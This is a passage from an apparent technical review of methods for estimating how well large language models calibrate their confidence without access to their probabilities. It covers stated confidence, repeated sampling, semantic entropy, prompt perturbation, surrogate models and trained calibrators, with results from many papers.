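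ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead compare the models with a random guesser that always reports 25%, which would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 did worse. This baseline is rather hard on models of middling accuracy, because someone who is nearly always wrong and knows it gets a good Brier score. Claude Opus 4.1 falls just short of the baseline, although its confidence did carry useful information.

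Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-5 up to a point. It scored 0.121 at high effort, but the difference from standard effort is within the variation between runs. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, well behind both older Gemini 2.5 models.

A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got a Brier score of 0.105, as good as the best models. But this is one person's result, and the reported figures are slightly inconsistent, since the volunteer's accuracy averages 66% across the four equal categories but is given as 70.5% overall.

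The mix of questions probably makes the best models look better than they would in ordinary use. A model can get much of its score by separating unanswerable questions, such as one about a kiosk, from answerable ones, such as one about square roots. Most users need a model to separate right from wrong answers to similar questions, which is harder.

### Hard and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions to see how overconfidence changes with difficulty. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

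That average combines overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. On logic problems from the US law school admission test, Claude Sonnet 4 stated 71% confidence and got 45% right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, it stated 83% and got 99% right. Subtracting ten points from every stated confidence would improve calibration on the logic problems but worsen it on the reading questions.

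Those tests differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which little besides difficulty changes. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model estimates the age at death and states the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables provide the actual probability, so the researchers can score each stated probability directly, without averaging over many right and wrong answers.

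With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, but the actual probability was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 81%, and the actual probability was 92%. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes too little with difficulty.

Michael and colleagues measured the effect by fitting a line to overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't adjust at all. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1. Its confidence averaged 80% and hardly depended on whether the margin was one year or twenty.

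Some of the reasoning models may have remembered the life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of this in over 70% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found them in only one of 751 replies from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still had a slope of 0.18, so memory probably isn't the whole explanation. Reasoning may not be the whole explanation either, because the chat models in the comparison include older and smaller ones.

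### When the answer is a judgement

Good results on factual questions are weak evidence of good results on other tasks. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had models rate texts on 14 qualities such as politeness and formality. A rating counted as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human rating, for example 10 points on a 100-point scale. The models also stated the probability that each rating would be correct. GPT-5 Mini had an ECE of 0.47 on these tasks, compared with 0.09 on ConfidenceBench. It may have been poor at predicting how closely its ratings would match those of human annotators, which is a different task from judging whether a sum is right.

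In the same study, filtering ratings by the model's stated confidence, which should have improved the data, moved an estimate further from the one based on human labels. GPT-5 Nano rated about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee by how strongly they favoured tighter policy. The slope relating this stance to inflation was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with all the model's ratings, and 0.026 with only the ratings whose confidence was above 90. The human figure comes from all the sentences, though, so part of the last drop may reflect which sentences the filter kept.

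### A few favourite numbers

Models, like people, tend to state confidence in multiples of 5. On LifeEval, 91% of the numbers from chat models were multiples of 5, as were 61% of those from reasoning models. If a model used all whole percentages equally often, the share would be about 20%. It was 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 99% for Claude Sonnet 4, though Michael and colleagues class both as reasoning models.

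Rounding alone does almost no harm. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a number by at most 2.5 percentage points, which adds at most 0.0006 to a calibrated model's expected Brier score. It is a bigger problem when most answers get the same few numbers. If a model gives 95% to 80 answers and eight of them are wrong, a reviewer can't tell from the stated confidence which of the 80 to check first. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came close to this on ConfidenceBench, where nearly all its numbers were either about 25% or between 80% and 100%.

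Recalibration can't distinguish between answers to which the model assigned the same stated confidence. That requires more information, such as the agreement between repeated samples or another model's token probabilities.

### A learned manner of speaking

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate the expressions of confidence in their training text, so a stated 90% might also reflect little more than how people talk when they give an answer. Training on human feedback could push models further towards stating high confidence if people prefer answers that sound sure.

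One way to test a model's stated confidence is to change the answer and see whether the confidence changes too. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, did this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They inserted an answer of their choice where the model would have written its own, then let the model fill in the probability. Answers that belonged to a different question got only 18% on average, so the stated confidence did depend on the answer. But right answers got only about 6 percentage points more than plausible wrong ones, and in 46% of these pairs both answers got the same probability.

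The wording of a right answer could affect a model's stated confidence more than whether the answer was right. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the standard form received 11 points more confidence than an alternative form that was also correct. When a model had answered wrongly, its wrong answer received about as much confidence as the right one. Someone who tries to catch mistakes by asking a model to rate an answer may therefore learn mostly whether the answer resembles something the model would have written.

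These are small models that didn't reason before rating, and larger ones may do better. In one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, each model received a short passage, a question and an answer presented as its own. OpenAI's o3 stated 54% confidence on average, close to the 52% of the answers that were right, with an ECE of 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96%. Both are reasoning models, so a user can't assume that a capable model will detect a wrong answer presented as its own.

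### Stated confidence against token probability

Users of text-only services can't see token probabilities. How much this matters depends on how stated confidence compares with those probabilities. Published comparisons disagree, and Kim and Kang found a likely reason. An answer's probability depends on the text that comes before it, and researchers have measured it after different texts.

Kim and Kang ran their five models on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. Each model gave a short answer and a stated confidence in one reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and measured the answer's token probability in different contexts. The bare context contained only the question and the word "Answer:". The original context contained the full prompt that had produced the answer, including the request for a confidence.

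The average token probability was 0.15 in the bare context and 0.73 in the original one. The difference is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer is an unlikely opening even when the model would go on to give the same answer.

The change affected the ranking of answers as well as the scale. Stated confidence, with an average AUROC of 0.70, looked clearly better than token probability in the bare context (0.57) but worse than token probability in the original context (0.76). The method with the higher AUROC changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only those where the difference was statistically clear in both contexts. The method with the lower ECE also changed in 8.

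Most of the shift came from the instruction to give a short guess. When Kim and Kang replaced the plain question with a request for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, stated confidence lost its average advantage. A paper that reports only that its baseline prompt "did not ask for confidence" therefore omits the information readers most need, which is how the prompt asked for an answer.

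Having a model reason before it answers can also bias the comparison between stated confidence and token probability. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence mostly had a slightly lower ECE than token probability on GPT-4o and two Llama models. But most of their prompts had the models reason first, so the probability of the final letter depended on that reasoning, which unfairly disadvantaged token probability.

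The original context gives the fairest of these comparisons for judging how far to trust a model's own answer, because the model wrote the answer in that context. There, token probability ranked answers better than stated confidence did by about 0.05 in AUROC, so the loss from seeing only text was modest. Kim and Kang tested no closed models and no models that reasoned before answering, so the loss on commercial reasoning models could be larger or smaller.

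Token probabilities, when users can get them, are best read under the prompt that will be used in practice. Kim and Kang compared the original context with a bare one and found that a correction fitted in one did not carry over to the other. Under a rule such as "send anything below 0.6 to a person", most answers would pass in the original context, but most would go to a person in the bare one.

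## Can repeated sampling stand in for the hidden probabilities?

A user who can't see a model's probabilities can still ask the same question ten times and count the answers. If the model gives an answer with probability 0.6, that answer should come up in about six of the ten replies. The count estimates the hidden probability, so the user doesn't have to trust the confidence the model states.

For models that reason before they answer, the count of each answer across samples can be more informative than the log-probability of the final letter, because it also reflects how often the reasoning leads to each answer.

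The count also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, two single-token answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 come up 69% and 31% of the time. Only a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Users of GPT-6 Astra can't choose the temperature, so their counts reflect whatever setting OpenAI uses.

### Counting answers by meaning

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and six replies share one meaning, three share another and one has a third. The simplest confidence score is the answer's frequency, which is 0.6 for the most common answer here. Its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15, so the model's true probability of giving that answer could easily be 0.45 or 0.75. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 96 replies.

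Choosing the most common answer also biases its frequency upwards. If a model is evenly split between two answers, whichever comes up more often makes up 62% of ten replies on average.

Counting is easy when the answers are letters or numbers, but free-text replies first have to be grouped by meaning. Semantic entropy does this with a small natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Two replies go into the same group only if each entails the other. For example, "March 1912" entails "1912", but "1912" doesn't entail "March 1912", so they go into separate groups. The NLI model can be much smaller than the model under test because it compares answers without checking which is right.

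Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy, weighted each meaning by its token probabilities. The text-only version uses the share of replies pₖ in each group k instead:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

If the replies fall into three meanings with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy H is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For ten replies, H ranges from 0 when all have the same meaning to ln 10, or 2.30, when each has a different meaning.

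Entropy and answer frequency can rank questions differently by risk. If a model splits its replies five and five between two answers, the entropy is 0.69. This is lower than the 0.90 in the first example, even though the top answer is less frequent, because only two answers are competing.

Entropy also describes the question as a whole, so it is 0.90 whether the user received the majority answer or the one that came up once. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) call a score for the whole question "uncertainty" and a score for a particular answer "confidence". They found that confidence more reliably predicts whether a given answer is right.

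### Measuring partial agreement

Sorting replies into groups requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair matches, but some pairs match only partly. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the question is which city had Zeus as its patron god, and the replies "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different. The judgements can also be inconsistent, with A matching B and B matching C but A not matching C.

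Lin and colleagues therefore give every pair of replies a similarity between 0 and 1. One option is Jaccard similarity, the number of words the two replies share divided by the number of distinct words in both. It takes little compute but is crude, giving "It is Paris" and "It is not Paris" a score of 0.75 although they contradict each other. The alternative is the probability, from an NLI model, that one reply entails the other, averaged over both directions.

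The replies and their similarities form a graph, with replies as nodes and similarities as the weights of the links between them. Several scores come from this graph:

- **Degree.** A reply's degree is the sum of its similarities to all the replies, including itself. One minus the average similarity over all pairs gives an uncertainty score for the question. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the example with six, three and one replies scores 1 − (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.54. Dividing a reply's degree by ten then gives its answer frequency.
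- **Eigenvalues.** This score estimates the number of meanings. It adds up max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the similarities and degrees. Three fully separate groups score exactly 3. Two replies with similarity s score 2/(1 + s), so "Olympia" and "Greece" would count as 1.33 meanings if their similarity were 0.5.
- **Eccentricity.** The Laplacian's eigenvectors assign each reply a position in space, and the score is the average distance from the centre.

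The eigenvalue score does not always depend on the size of the groups. When ten sampled answers form three fully separate groups, the score is 3 whether the groups contain eight, one and one answers or four, three and three. The degree score is 0.34 for the more lopsided split and 0.66 for the more even one.

### Ten identical wrong answers

If all ten replies give the same wrong answer, its frequency is 1, the entropy is 0, and the graph scores indicate complete agreement. Sampling detects instability, so it misses any error that a model makes consistently, even with a hundred replies instead of ten.

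Ten identical replies also give only a rough idea of an answer's probability. An answer with probability 0.95 comes up ten times in a row 60% of the time, and one with probability 0.999 does so 99% of the time. Ten replies therefore can't reliably distinguish the two, though a visible log-probability would show the difference immediately. This is a serious limitation because post-trained models often give their answers probabilities close to 1.

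In *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026), confidence estimated from repeated sampling was almost exactly as miscalibrated as the models' own log-probabilities on the same classification tasks. Over three tasks, GPT-4o mini's expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.206 with log-probabilities and 0.199 with the agreement among 15 samples. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an ECE of 0.175 with either.

Sampling was a poorer substitute for the hidden probabilities when used to rank answers. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the model's own probability had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.70, while agreement among samples had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53. On three of the tasks, agreement, entropy and a third sampling score had identical AUROCs, probably because the 15 samples were nearly always unanimous, so the scores barely differed from one answer to the next.

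### Disturbing the question

A model that repeats a wrong answer to the same prompt may change it when the prompt changes. SPUQ, a method from 2024, rewords the question several times and checks whether the answer survives. If y₀ is the answer to the original question x₀, and yᵢ is the answer to rewording xᵢ, the confidence is

C = Σᵢ s(x₀, xᵢ) s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σᵢ s(x₀, xᵢ),

where s is the similarity between two texts. The weights reduce the influence of rewordings that stray from the original question. Suppose three rewordings with similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 produce the original answer, and a looser one with 0.6 produces an unrelated answer. The confidence is 2.6/3.2 = 0.81, compared with 0.75 if all four counted equally.

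Paraphrasing the question for each sample may not be worth the effort. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared several methods on six tests, averaging over 16 models. Agreement across paraphrases had a lower AUROC than agreement across plain repeats on every test, and a higher ECE. They suggest that the model writing the paraphrases sometimes changes the question's meaning, and a different answer then doesn't indicate doubt.

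Wu and colleagues keep the question's wording and put a neutral sentence on the same topic before it. For instance, they tell the model that artists can release EPs in any year of their career, then ask which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They collect 30 replies to the original question and 30 to versions with an added sentence. Their score, cross-contextual consistency, is one minus a normalised distance between the two distributions of answers.

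Sampling with the added sentences beat plain repetition on all six tests, raising AUROC by between 0.015 and 0.079. Calibration improved most on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that most of the models got wrong, where ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.17. The added sentences seem to have changed some wrong answers that plain repetition kept producing. But on high school statistics questions, AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, and Wu and colleagues found a cluster of these questions that models answered wrongly whatever the context.

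As defined, the score gives full marks to a model that guesses at random both with and without the added sentence, because the two distributions are the same. In a finite sample, random guesses seldom match exactly, which may be why the score works anyway. The score also uses 60 replies per question, so the extra replies may account for some of its advantage.

Jawad and Caragea go further and try to mislead the model. Their method, CaliDist, works on classification tasks with a fixed list of labels. After the model has answered, the method asks again with a distractor for each label the model didn't choose, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives that label as the answer. It then computes two quantities from the k new replies:

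μ = (1/k) Σ (confidence of each reply that changed its label),

δ = |original confidence − average confidence under distraction|.

Suppose a model picks a label with 0.90 confidence. One distractor leaves the label unchanged but lowers confidence to 0.85, and another makes the model switch labels, with 0.70 confidence in the new one. Then μ is 0.70/2 = 0.35 and δ is 0.90 − (0.85 + 0.70)/2 = 0.125. CaliDist combines these into a reliability score, (1 − μ)/δ = 5.2, rescales it and passes it through a logistic curve. This gives a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the original confidence. Because the factor can't raise confidence, CaliDist can't correct an underconfident model.

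CaliDist's main result, a fall in average ECE from 23% to 7%, overstates what the distractors contribute, because Jawad and Caragea fitted the logistic curve on 200 labelled examples but didn't correct the sampling methods in the same way. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary temperature scaling had an average Brier score of 0.182 and the best version of CaliDist had 0.180, so most of the gain on that model probably came from the labels. The distractors did add information on Qwen3 8B, where AUROC was 0.04 to 0.10 higher than with the model's own probability.

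The results for text-only access are weaker. When CaliDist started from log-probabilities, it cut GPT-4o mini's average ECE from 0.206 to between 0.028 and 0.041, depending on the style of distractor. When it started from the model's stated confidence, ECE was 0.119 before and between 0.109 and 0.122 after. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern. The text-only version roughly halved ECE on two open models, but Jawad and Caragea's statement that it did so "in every single setting" doesn't match their figures, which include a few small increases. A method like this would be most useful for commercial models that don't provide log-probabilities, but these results give little reason to expect it to help much with them.

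### Combining agreement with self-assessment

Another response to consistent errors is to ask the model about its answer as well as counting its replies. BSDetector, by Chen and Mueller, does this with a multiple-choice question, because, as Xie and colleagues explain, models asked for a number from 0 to 100 often overstate it. The reply scores 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect", and

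confidence = 0.7 × agreement + 0.3 × self-assessment.

These weights limit the effect of the self-assessment. If the samples all agree on a wrong answer and the model then rates it incorrect, the confidence is still 0.7.

DiNCo, a newer hybrid, also asks the model how confident it is in rival answers. A model might state 90% confidence in its own answer and, when asked separately, 60% in an incompatible one. The probabilities of incompatible answers can't add up to more than 1, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.5 to get 0.6. Before dividing, it reduces the weight of rivals that duplicate each other or don't conflict with the answer. It then averages the result with the agreement among samples. If every sample gave this answer, the average would be (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, so an answer that never changes can still get a confidence below 1.

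SteerConf prompts a model with the same question in tones ranging from very cautious to very confident. It multiplies the average stated confidence by a measure of its consistency and by the share of replies that gave the most common answer. If the average is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and four of five replies agree, the result is 0.8 × 0.89 × 0.8 = 0.57. Each multiplication lowers the confidence, which helps with overconfident models but can leave the result too low.

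### Twenty-four methods on the same questions

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of these methods. It covers 24 methods that need only a model's text output, tested on Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini. The open-ended questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (combining several facts) and CoQA (questions within a conversation), and the multiple-choice questions came from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Each set had 500 questions. The methods that rely on repeated sampling used five replies per question at a temperature of 1.

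For selected methods, the table gives averages over the three open-ended sets on the left and for TruthfulQA on the right. "Full distribution" is the prompt that has the model spread probabilities adding up to 1 over several candidate answers. A dash means Wang and Zhang didn't test the method on that kind of question.

| Method | Open-ended AUROC | Open-ended ECE | Multiple-choice AUROC | Multiple-choice ECE |
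|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated number, one reply | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.758 | 0.173 |
| Full distribution, one reply | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.795 | 0.089 |
| Full distribution, five replies | 0.825 | 0.086 | 0.844 | 0.060 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 | 0.692 | 0.166 |
| Degree | 0.782 | 0.135 | – | – |
| SPUQ | 0.776 | 0.145 | – | – |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | 0.173 | – | – |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.127 | – | – |
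| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 | 0.765 | 0.099 |
| Collab (ten agents deliberate) | 0.787 | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.096 |
| COTA (agreement between reasoning steps) | 0.698 | 0.283 | 0.502 | 0.165 |
| T3 | – | – | 0.858 | 0.134 |
| UF | – | – | 0.856 | 0.120 |

AUROC is a fairer basis than ECE for comparing the sampling methods. Many of them don't produce a probability, so their ECE depends on a conversion that Wang and Zhang fitted on 50 other questions.

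The eleven sampling methods performed similarly on open-ended questions, with average AUROCs between 0.756 and 0.783. Those that compared replies with an NLI model tended to do slightly better than those that compared sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. Wang and Zhang suggest this is because two replies can be close in general meaning and still conflict on a name or date. Semantic entropy ranked near the bottom, perhaps because five replies can produce only seven different entropy values, which leaves many questions tied.

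A single reply containing a full distribution ranked answers about as well as agreement among five replies, and using both worked better than either alone. Wang and Zhang collected five such replies, grouped the answers by meaning and averaged the confidence. This gave the best calibration of any method on open-ended questions and nearly the best discrimination. DiNCo and SteerConf, which also combine agreement with stated confidence, matched it or came close on AUROC. BSDetector combines them too but did no better than ordinary sampling, so how a method combines the two signals matters.

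Methods that examined the model's reasoning did badly. COTA checks whether the steps in one chain of reasoning match those in another, though two sound arguments for the same answer can share few steps. On multiple-choice questions, it did no better than guessing. Discussion between several copies of a model gave mixed results. Collab ranked open-ended answers slightly better than plain sampling did, but a method that builds a tree of arguments for and against an answer reached an AUROC of only 0.721.

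On multiple-choice questions, the methods that ranked answers best used the known options. T3 has the model argue for each option in turn, then shows it all the arguments and asks for probabilities. UF combines the entropy of the sampled answers with a test of how firmly the model sticks to an option when "all other options are wrong" replaces it in the list. Semantic entropy ranked answers worse than a single stated number did. T3 may also lower accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 66% of the questions correctly with T3, compared with about 80% when it gave one answer and one number. Five replies with a full distribution came close to T3 and UF on AUROC and had half their ECE or less.

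The results for GPT-5 mini, the only closed model in the comparison, differed from the averages. Across the three open-ended sets, a single reply with a full distribution had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for SPUQ, the best of the eleven sampling methods. Wang and Zhang think GPT-5 mini may vary its wording more than the other models, which would make replies with the same meaning look different. The CoQA part of the full distribution's average is noisy because GPT-5 mini got fewer than 30 of the 500 questions wrong with that prompt, but the full distribution also did better on the other two sets.

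Sampling can also worsen calibration when a model is already well calibrated. On CoQA, GPT-5 mini was right about 95% of the time, and its ECE was 0.010 when it stated a single confidence number in one reply. Averaging over five replies raised the ECE to 0.108, probably because a few stray answers lowered confidence that had been about right. SteerConf selected correct answers 96% of the time but pushed confidence so far below that rate that its ECE was 0.44.

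Sampling may work better with more than five replies. When Wang and Zhang increased the number on Qwen3 4B, the AUROC of the sampling methods generally kept rising, while that of methods based on stated confidence fluctuated without a steady gain. The comparison also covers only questions with short, checkable answers, so it doesn't show which method to use for long reports or for agents that take many steps.

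### What ten samples cost

Sending the same prompt ten times costs ten times as much as sending it once. In one of Jawad and Caragea's tasks, prompts averaged 1,064 tokens and replies 74, so one answer took an average of 1,138 tokens and ten would take 11,380.

The increase is smaller if a provider charges for the prompt only once when it returns several replies. The same ten answers would then take 1,804 tokens, and would cost 3.3 times as much as one answer if output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. This discount saves a much smaller share of the cost with reasoning models because most of their tokens are output. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning added to each reply, ten replies would cost about nine times as much as one even if the prompt were charged only once.

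Comparing the replies also takes computation. Ten replies form 45 pairs, and checking entailment in both directions takes 90 runs of the NLI model. Each run takes little computation, but the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of replies, reaching 870 for 30 replies. The user doesn't have to wait ten times as long for ten replies, since the requests can run at the same time.

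Methods that change the prompt vary widely in how much computation they need. Wu and colleagues collected 60 replies per question, which would be hard to justify in everyday use. With three distractors, CaliDist used about 5,600 tokens per question on the task above, including the original answer, or roughly five times as many as answering once.

Drawing ten samples for only one query in ten raises the bill to 1.9 times the original, instead of ten times. Choosing the queries with low stated confidence would miss confident errors, so it may be better to choose those where a mistake would do the most harm. For the other queries, asking the model for a full distribution uses a few more output tokens than asking for one number, and in Wang and Zhang's tests it ranked answers about as well as five samples did.

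## Can a second model supply the confidence?

Repeated sampling means paying for more replies from the closed model. A user can instead get the confidence from another model, using only the closed model's text. This second model can be an open one whose probabilities are available or a small one trained to predict whether the closed model is right.

### Borrowed probabilities

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, gave the same questions to GPT-4 and to Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They kept GPT-4's answer, but for the confidence they used the probability that Llama 2, the "surrogate" model, assigned to its own answer. They drew up to 250 questions from each of twelve multiple-choice tests, in subjects such as medicine, law and common misconceptions. On average, GPT-4 answered 73.5% correctly and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 58.8% correctly.

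Their main measure is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve. To calculate it, sort the answers by confidence, keep only the most confident share c, and call the accuracy of those answers A(c). The area is the average of A(c) over all shares:

Area = ∫₀¹ A(c) dc

Shrivastava and colleagues abbreviate this area to AUC, but it differs from AUROC. Random confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy, but it gives an area equal to the accuracy, so a more accurate model gets a larger area even if its confidence is useless. In the earlier example with 100 answers, accuracy was 0.64 and the area would be 0.69. For GPT-4 on these twelve tests, random confidence would give an area of 73.5% and a perfect ranking about 95%.

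| Source of the confidence in GPT-4's answer | Area | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 | 0.164 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.657 | 0.242 |
| Mixture of the two | 83.4% | 0.699 | 0.123 |
| Stated confidence combined over five samples | 82.8% | 0.719 | 0.187 |
| Mixture of Llama 2 and the five samples | 84.6% | 0.741 | 0.164 |

Replacing GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama 2's probability enlarged the area on nine of the twelve tests, but the average AUROC hardly changed and expected calibration error (ECE) got worse. That isn't surprising, because Llama 2's probabilities relate to its own accuracy, which was about 15 percentage points lower than GPT-4's. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, GPT-4 was right 94% of the time, and using Llama 2's probability as the confidence in GPT-4's answers gave an ECE of 0.37.

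The mixture is a weighted average:

confidence = (1 − α) × stated confidence + α × surrogate's probability

The best weight α for GPT-4 was 0.4. If GPT-4 states 0.9 for two answers, and Llama 2 has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 on those questions, the mixture gives 0.86 and 0.70. Shrivastava and colleagues don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing α, so the mixture's results may slightly overstate its performance. However, an α of 0.001 needs no tuning and gave an area of 83.0%, which is nearly as large.

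A weight that small reorders only answers with almost the same stated confidence. GPT-4 gave exactly 0.9 to half of its answers and used only eight different values in total, while Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 different values. Most of the mixture's benefit therefore came from breaking ties in GPT-4's stated confidence.

### Shared difficulty

Llama 2 can help to rank GPT-4's answers because the two models tend to get the same questions wrong. The correlation between GPT-4's correctness and that of the large Llama 2 was 0.39, compared with 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter version, which was also a poorer surrogate. A surrogate doesn't have to answer a hard question correctly, as long as it spreads its probability over several options.

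The borrowed confidence depends on the question but not on GPT-4's answer. If GPT-4 answers C and Llama 2 gives B a probability of 0.95, the method gives C a confidence of 0.95, although Llama 2's probability for C is at most 0.05. The method also can't detect a mistake that GPT-4 makes on an easy question, or a wrong answer that both models give with high confidence.

Borrowed confidence should also get worse as the target model, whose answers are being scored, becomes more accurate than the surrogate. Llama 2 will have low confidence on many questions that a much stronger model always gets right, so its confidence will be a poor guide to that model's errors. The results fit this. With Llama 2 as the surrogate, AUROC was 0.71 for GPT-3.5 (about as accurate as Llama 2), 0.67 for the more accurate Claude 1.3 and 0.66 for GPT-4. The accuracy gap between GPT-4 and Llama 2 was widest on TruthfulQA,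 at 84% to 52%, among the twelve datasets. Replacing GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama 2's there lowered AUROC from 0.67 to below 0.55.

### Disagreement between models

Comparing the models' answers avoids the problem of trusting answer C because another model is sure of answer B. It may also catch some errors that repeated sampling misses, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times may still disagree with other models.

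Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compute three quantities from a similarity score between pairs of replies:

A = 1 − average similarity among the target model's own replies

T = 1 − average similarity between the target's replies and other models' replies

E = T − A

A is the inconsistency that ordinary sampling measures, E is the extra disagreement that appears when other models' replies are included, and T, the score they recommend, is A + E. Suppose the target model always gives the same wrong answer, and other models' replies have an average similarity of 0.3 to it. Then A is 0, which suggests certainty, but E and T are both 0.7. Because A cancels out of the sum, a user who wants only T can skip computing A and compare the target's replies directly with the other models' replies.

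The main experiments used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation. On every task, two replies from each of the five models gave a higher average AUROC than ten replies from the target alone. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On SimpleQA, the total raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

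The gains look smaller when a user relies on uncertainty to decide which questions the models should answer. When the models answered only the 80% of HotpotQA questions with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy was 66.2% with A and 69.2% with T. On TriviaQA, it was 69.0% and 70.2%. E alone did worse on TriviaQA, at 61.8%, so disagreement with other models works better when it is added to self-consistency than when it replaces it.

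Disagreement was most informative on tasks where the models mostly got the same questions right, because their correct answers agree and their mistakes tend to differ. Disagreement was least informative on summarisation, where two good summaries can differ widely. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that models trained on similar data can share an error, which makes a wrong answer look well supported. Most large models are trained on overlapping web text, so shared errors could be common for widely repeated falsehoods.

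### Learning from labelled answers

A surrogate's uncertainty may or may not match the target's errors. A separate model, called an external calibrator, can learn which signs accompany errors if it is trained on examples of the target's answers labelled right or wrong.

Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, built a simple one from the target's reactions to changes in the prompt. They obtained five replies under each of five conditions:

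- the original prompt
- a paraphrase, made by translating the text into French and back
- a version with some sentences in a different order
- a version that repeats a sentence containing a name
- a version without common words such as "the" and "are"

Each condition gives two features: the number of distinct meanings among the replies and the average overlap in their wording. An eleventh feature, for longer replies, is the probability that one part of a reply contradicts another. Logistic regression turns the features into a confidence, as in Platt scaling but with up to eleven separately weighted inputs instead of one.

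Pedapati and colleagues fitted the weights on 1,000 labelled questions per dataset. For GPT-4, AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 on four question-answering datasets, 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the best untrained method on each. ECE was 0.01 or 0.02. With 250 labels, AUROC was still between 0.89 and 0.93.

A predictor fitted on one model's replies also worked for another model on the same dataset. One fitted on Llama 2 13B had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.94 on GPT-4's answers. Someone could therefore collect the labels with an open model and apply the predictor to a closed one, but they would still need about 25 replies per question from the closed model. Using three replies per condition instead of five lowered AUROC by at most 0.03.

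The labels are a weakness because an answer counted as right if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer, so a correct answer in unusual words could count as wrong. Five of the features also measure overlap in wording, so the predictor may partly have learned which questions produce variable wording. The approach was also much weaker on some summaries, with an AUROC of only 0.57 for those written by BART, an older summarisation model.

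*Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) presents APRICOT, a method that needs no repeated queries because its predictor reads only the question and the answer. APRICOT sets a target confidence for each training question by grouping similar questions and taking the target model's accuracy within each group. If the model gets 14 of 20 similar questions about rivers right, all 20 get a target of 0.70, including the 6 it got wrong. These targets are less noisy than scoring each answer 1 or 0, but they train the predictor to recognize the kinds of question the model often gets wrong rather than individual wrong answers. Ulmer and colleagues report competitive calibration error on questions that a model has to answer from memory.

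### Pinocchio

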